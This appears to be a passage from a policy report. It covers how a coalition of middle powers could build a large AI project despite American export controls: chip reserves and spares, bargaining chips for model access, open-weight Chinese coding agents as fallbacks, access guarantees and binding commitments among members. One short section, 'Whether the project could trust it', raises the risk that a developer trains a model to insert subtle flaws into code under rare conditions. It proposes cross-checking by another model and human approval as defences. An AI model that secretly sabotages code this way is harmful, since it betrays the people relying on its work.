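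Juijn and colleagues wrote the scenario to argue for urgent action, and it does not show what governments will do. But the stockpiling is quite plausible. A coalition that announced its threat long before it needed chips would give American companies time to store spare parts and memory, which would reduce L.

### Trading chips for access to models

Some proposals would use the same supply chain to gain access to American models instead of protecting a rival developer. Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States and advises them not to develop frontier AI. It suggests a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which they would keep supplying the American AI industry in return for models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

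The deal depends on the US needing allies against China. If Washington refused, Forethought thinks the middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though it admits this is far outside what governments would now consider. The threat would be very large, but q would be small because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be arming the country they fear most. Selling to China would also turn a trade dispute into a security dispute, and many Americans who dislike tariffs on allies would then support retaliation.

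Another difficulty is that the allies would deliver machines and memory now, while the United States would have to keep its promise for years, perhaps after AI had made it much stronger. Forethought's most extreme answer is to give allies the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. No American government is likely to accept that, and an ally that prepared it secretly would be taking a far greater risk than a dispute over AI services justifies.

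Hosting American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, which Leicht also favours, is far more realistic. Forethought adds that hosting them would strengthen the AI companies against their own government. In the epilogue to *Europe 2031*, a former EU official regrets that Europe didn't cut permit times from two years to three months and attract tens of gigawatts of these data centres. She thinks Europe could have had 15 or 20 per cent of the world's computing power within five years, enough to make Washington hesitate before cutting Europe off.

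A host government could threaten to take over American-owned data centres on its territory if Washington blocked the project's own chip supply. Data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts would contain about as many chips as the whole reference project. The government would not control the models running in them, because an American company could delete those remotely.

Seizing them would probably end American investment in the country for years, and the chips would come without support from Nvidia or the owner. It would also be far more hostile than refusing to sell a machine. The threat's one practical advantage over the coercion shield is that the host could act alone and within days, without a vote in Brussels or help from Seoul. A host that discussed the threat openly would probably get fewer data centres, because American companies would consider the risk when deciding where to build.

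## Preparations: chip stocks, open-weight models and binding commitments among members

If Washington ignored a counter-threat, the coalition would need chips already in stock, coding agents that run on its own machines, and members with too much to lose by leaving. The chips and agents would also help against an emergency order like the one in June 2026, which comes with no demand to bargain over. The costs and lead times in the table are rough estimates.

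| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month chip reserve | $68–75 billion | A year or more | Loses value quickly; chips are scarce |
| Spares for installed chips | About $7 billion | Arrive with the main order | Add no computing power |
| Open-weight coding agents | About $1.4 billion in chips | Weeks to install, months to adapt tools | New versions may stop coming |
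| Access guarantee | Data-centre sites or trade concessions | One to two years | Washington can override it |
| Contributions paid in advance | No extra money, but $500 billion at the start | A year or more of votes | Bind members least when the project is failing |
| Compensation fund | $10–20 billion a year | Six to twelve months | Covers only losses that money can repair |

### Buying chips early

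The reference project would install about 750,000 chips a year. At $90,000 to $100,000 each, including buildings and power equipment, a 12-month reserve would cost $67.5 billion to $75 billion, roughly a seventh of the whole budget. The final bill need not rise by that much, because the project would be buying the chips for its final year early rather than buying extra, but it would end up with older chips.

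Woodward and Rogoyski mention the steep depreciation of AI hardware without giving a rate. If chips and servers made up two thirds of the price of a $71 billion reserve and lost 30 per cent of their value each year, they would be worth $47 billion at first, $33 billion after one year and $23 billion after two. The first year's loss of $14 billion would in effect be an insurance premium.

A lost year would waste about $125 billion of the project's spending. If the reserve prevented that loss completely, it would be worth its premium once the chance of a block that year exceeded 14/125, or 11 per cent. In a three-year block, however, the project would run out of new chips after the first year and still fall behind.

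The project could hardly build a true reserve of chips in its first year. It would have to find 1.5 million chips instead of 750,000 in a market where larger customers have already booked most of the supply, and it would be foolish to keep any in a warehouse while researchers waited for machines. In practice, buying early would mean paying for earlier delivery and having sites and power ready so that each chip could be used on arrival.

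The EU's gigafactories could hold a chip reserve that earns some income. Governments could write contracts that let them reassign some of the 700,000 chips if the US imposed a block. Until then, companies and universities could rent the chips. Displaced customers would complain, and the first sites won't run until about mid-2028.

Brookings recommends that middle powers buy advanced chips jointly and keep strategic inventories. Small buyers would gain most from joint purchasing. For example, Japan's Noetra, a robotics venture backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, too few to give it much bargaining power with Nvidia. Members that ordered the same generation of chips could also share spares.

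Washington could easily name a single joint buyer in an is-informed letter, but it would have to write a broader rule to cover separate orders. Each buyer would still have to state truthfully who would use the chips, since a false statement would break American export law and give Washington a good reason to stop deliveries.

Spares are probably the best value. At the five per cent yearly failure rate assumed earlier, 112,500 spares, costing about $7 billion, would keep a stock of 750,000 chips at full size for three years. An old chip still works as a spare for a machine of the same age.

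### Open-weight models as replacement coding agents

If the project lost its American coding agents today, the best replacement would be a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the model's parameters on 4 November 2026. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, its score on a broad index on 3 December matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier.

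The gap looks smaller on coding. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on realistic tasks in a computer's command line. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The independent tester Artificial Analysis got 67 per cent for K3.1 Pro, its highest score at the time, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

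A working lab would probably notice a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 behind on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about four and a half months. In September the lag mattered mainly for tasks of 8 to 12 hours, since both kinds of model could do shorter tasks and neither could do longer ones. Mozilla also cites a test of finding scattered facts in very long texts, a skill that an agent maintaining a large training program needs constantly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and China's DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent.

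The gap also changes fast. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at its launch in October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that it was 11 or 12 points behind by 4 December.

Even so, the project's situation would be much more like having a weaker agent than having none. A weaker agent would add less than three months to the 24-month plan, according to the earlier estimate.

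### The hardware it would need

The download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 15 Blackwell chips. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, the model it developed into K3.1 Pro. One such group would cost about $6 million.

The project's staff would need many groups. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and each of these takes roughly two arithmetic operations. Suppose 3,150 researchers and engineers each keep 20 agents running, and each agent writes 50 tokens a second:

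3,150 × 20 × 50 × 2 × 104 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Generating text uses chips inefficiently. If Blackwell chips ran at 10 per cent of their theoretical speed, the project's agents would need about 2,900 of them. Reading long files might raise this fivefold, to nearly 15,000 chips costing $1.4 billion. That is only two per cent of the first year's deliveries, but even all of Germany's Jupiter supercomputer could not replace them, because its chips are older and slower. A cutoff in the first months, before the project had its own clusters, would therefore force it to ration its agents.

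### Whether the project could trust it

A model on isolated machines can't send anything to Beijing. But a developer could train it to insert subtle flaws into software under rare conditions, and no current test can rule that out. There is no public evidence that Moonshot has done so. The project could have a model from another country, such as Amazon's Ergo, check the code Kimi writes, and require people to approve changes to the most sensitive systems.

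Moonshot's download page also tells users to load the model with a setting that runs code supplied with the parameters. Engineers should inspect this code before using the setting, since they can read it line by line, which they can't usefully do with the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

Ordinary unreliability might do more harm than sabotage. Moonshot warned that Kimi K3 could make unexpected decisions when instructions were ambiguous, and advised users to set explicit limits. K3.1 Pro is also a weaker choice for testing the project's own defences, because Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Open-weight models were already six to seven months behind on cyber tasks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

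### Why holding the weights matters

A downloaded model is a file that neither its developer nor a foreign government can switch off remotely, whereas a hired agent stops when its supplier withdraws permission. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (parameters), and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints.

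Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough machines to run them. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company would make them dependent again, because a government can cut off that access too. They also recommend regular practice in switching to the fallback. This would matter because open models can be harder to deploy. Developers in a survey by Mozilla and SlashData got them into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and Mozilla blames poor tools more than weak models.

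Governments can still stop the next version. A copy of K3.1 Pro, now about three months behind the frontier, would be about 15 months behind after a year without updates.

Beijing itself might stop the supply of Chinese open-weight models. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's top models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

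In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs, but the controls would cover transferring a model or deploying it on foreign servers. The proposal would restrict the form of access that a coalition most needs. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly and license them abroad, so Beijing may want to supervise these exports more than ban them.

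The US government considered banning Chinese open-weight models in the summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). By October it was relying on procurement bans and technical defences instead (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

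A listing would not by itself forbid a German lab from running a model it already had. But American hosting sites might remove the files, so the project should keep its own copies. Downloading all of K3.1 Pro over a 100-gigabit connection would take less than four minutes.

### Guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing assurances of the kind used in energy and defence. These would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. Europe failed to get even an informal promise in June 2026.

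A written promise would be hard to enforce. No European court could compel Washington to keep it, and a commercial contract normally excuses a supplier whose own government forbids delivery. Refunds would help little. Returning the whole $3 billion budget for coding agents would cover less than a fifth of the $17 billion needed to employ the staff through the 16-month delay that a complete cutoff might cause.

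A guarantee is stronger if the supplier has already handed something over. An American company could keep an encrypted copy of its model in a Norwegian data centre and give the key to a trustee with no American business. The trustee would release the key if service stopped for more than, say, ten days. The company would fear theft, so it would probably agree to this only for an older model. Washington would also have to license the arrangement in advance.

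The two sides could also trade in small instalments. Members would tie each quarter's deliveries of memory or chipmaking parts to their access to American AI in the previous quarter, so that neither side would gain much by breaking the deal at any point. This would work until American AI became so valuable that Washington no longer minded losing the next delivery.

### Separate offers to members

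Washington might not need to cut anything off if it could persuade enough members to leave. Leicht doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse an offer of massive data-centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls. A member has reason to stay if:

V + F ≥ O + P

V is the value the member expects from its share, including secure access to the models, minus the payments it still owes. F is whatever else it would lose by leaving, O is the value of the American offer, and P is the penalty it would avoid by accepting.

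Suppose a member has promised a tenth of the $500 billion, values its share at $60 billion and has paid the first of four equal yearly instalments. It still owes $37.5 billion, so V is $22.5 billion. Washington offers data centres worth $15 billion and threatens tariffs that would cost the member $20 billion. If F is zero, the member leaves, because V is less than the $35 billion total of the offer and the threat. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how other arrangements would change its decision.

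| Arrangement | V + F | O + P | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments | 22.5 | 35 | Leaves |
| Full payment at the start | 60 | 35 | Stays |
| Full payment, but a failed training run halves the share's value | 30 | 35 | Leaves |
| Failed run, but leaving also costs $8 billion of hosted computing | 38 | 35 | Stays |
| Failed run, no hosting, and a fund covers half the penalty | 30 | 25 | Stays |

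Paying in advance discourages members from leaving only if they can't withdraw unspent money. If this member could take back $37.5 billion, leaving would be as attractive as under yearly payments. Leicht therefore proposes locking in contributions of talent and infrastructure as well as money.

Locked equity gives members the least reason to stay when the project is doing badly, which is when they are most likely to want to leave. A new government might also sue for its money or keep the machines on its territory. The treaty could discourage other members from following by dividing a departing member's share among those that remain. If a member with a 10 per cent stake left, another member's 10 per cent stake would grow to 11.1 per cent, and that remaining member would gain as long as the departure reduced the company's value by less than 10 per cent.

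Spreading the computing power over several countries gives each host a stake in the project and limits how much any one of them can take by leaving. With six equal hosts, the project would lose about 500,000 of its 3 million chips if one left. If one country hosted half, its departure could end the project. But large training runs work best on chips that are close together, and every extra site needs its own permits, staff and guards. Four to six sites of about a gigawatt each seem a reasonable compromise.

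A compensation fund lowers P. Washington would probably aim its tariffs at one or two members, so a fund financed by all members would work like insurance. An extra 10 per cent tariff on the whole EU might cost its companies about $20 billion a year, by the lower of the earlier estimates. A fund of $10 billion to $20 billion would cover at least half of that.

The fund should not pay exporters according to how much they sell in America, because Washington could treat such payments as subsidies and offset them with tariffs, known as countervailing duties. Support for wages and retraining in the affected towns would be safer. Members that rely on American missile warnings would still be easy to tempt away from the coalition.

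Members would also need to agree in advance on what counts as an attack. Ward-Jackson and McBride propose an AI equivalent of Article 5, the NATO clause under which an attack on one ally is an attack on all. They warn that without agreed thresholds, governments could become paralysed when they needed to replace a model quickly.

Existing cooperation is much looser than this. Neither Canada's entry into the EU's supercomputer network in 2026 nor the European Future AI Initiative could keep a member from accepting a $35 billion inducement to leave, but both let officials settle rules on access and security while the stakes are low. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* goes further and proposes a jointly governed "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that would train models and serve as the basis for partnerships with countries such as Canada, Japan and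 South Korea.

### A low profile or an open announcement

In Leicht's ideal start, researchers and officials move quickly "but under the surface". He also hopes to sign a contract for coding agents before Washington notices that the project might succeed. A quiet start would protect the project in the months when a cutoff would do the most damage.

Brookings, which proposes a smaller programme, recommends that the coalition expect American pressure and say openly that it is strengthening supply chains, not ending cooperation with the United States. This would make it harder for officials in Washington to present the programme as hostile, whereas a hidden project would look worse once they found it.

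The project couldn't stay secret for long, because parliaments must vote on the money, Nvidia must know who its customer is, and thousands of researchers must hear about the jobs. A counter-threat also has to be public to deter anyone. But if governments announced the project a year before paying for it, Washington would have that year to make separate offers to individual members.

Members should probably start with steps that governments might take anyway, such as securing power for data centres, storing open-weight models and buying chips for public research, and take them quietly. They could then negotiate their commitments in private and announce the project when they were ready to vote and pay. News would surely leak, but Washington would have less time to divide them.

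### The layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski think it unrealistic for any state other than the United States and China to keep pace with frontier training. They instead propose several layers of protection: negotiated access, domestic machines for running trained models, open-weight models as a fallback, pooled regional capacity, skilled people and basic cyber security.

By one estimate, machines for government and critical infrastructure would cost a country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost a few million, and testing and training staff tens of millions a year. If ten countries spent $300 million each, the total would be $3 billion, or 0.6 per cent of the reference project's budget.

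The strategy could start working within months, and Washington would have little reason to object. The US president gave similar instructions to the country's own national-security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum, telling them to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. Britain has adopted much of the approach, with £2 billion to expand public computing and a national open-weight model due in late 2026, but British users still lost access to Fable 5 in June.

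The protection would also be limited at these prices. A country could install about 2,100 chips for $200 million. These would run about 9,000 coding agents at once, on the assumptions used above for the project's staff. That might keep ministries and power grids working but would do little for the rest of the economy. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". It would handle routine work such as sorting security alerts, but attackers might have better AI.

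Leicht's objection to fast followers applies here too. If Washington restricted access to frontier models and Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs, the layers would preserve old models, but a coalition would still need large clusters and experienced researchers to train competitive new ones. The layers would still be useful because the project would need fallback agents, skilled staff and secure machines in its first 18 months. A coalition could build the layers before deciding whether to commit the $500 billion, although Leicht warns that hiring researchers away from American labs will become less effective with time.
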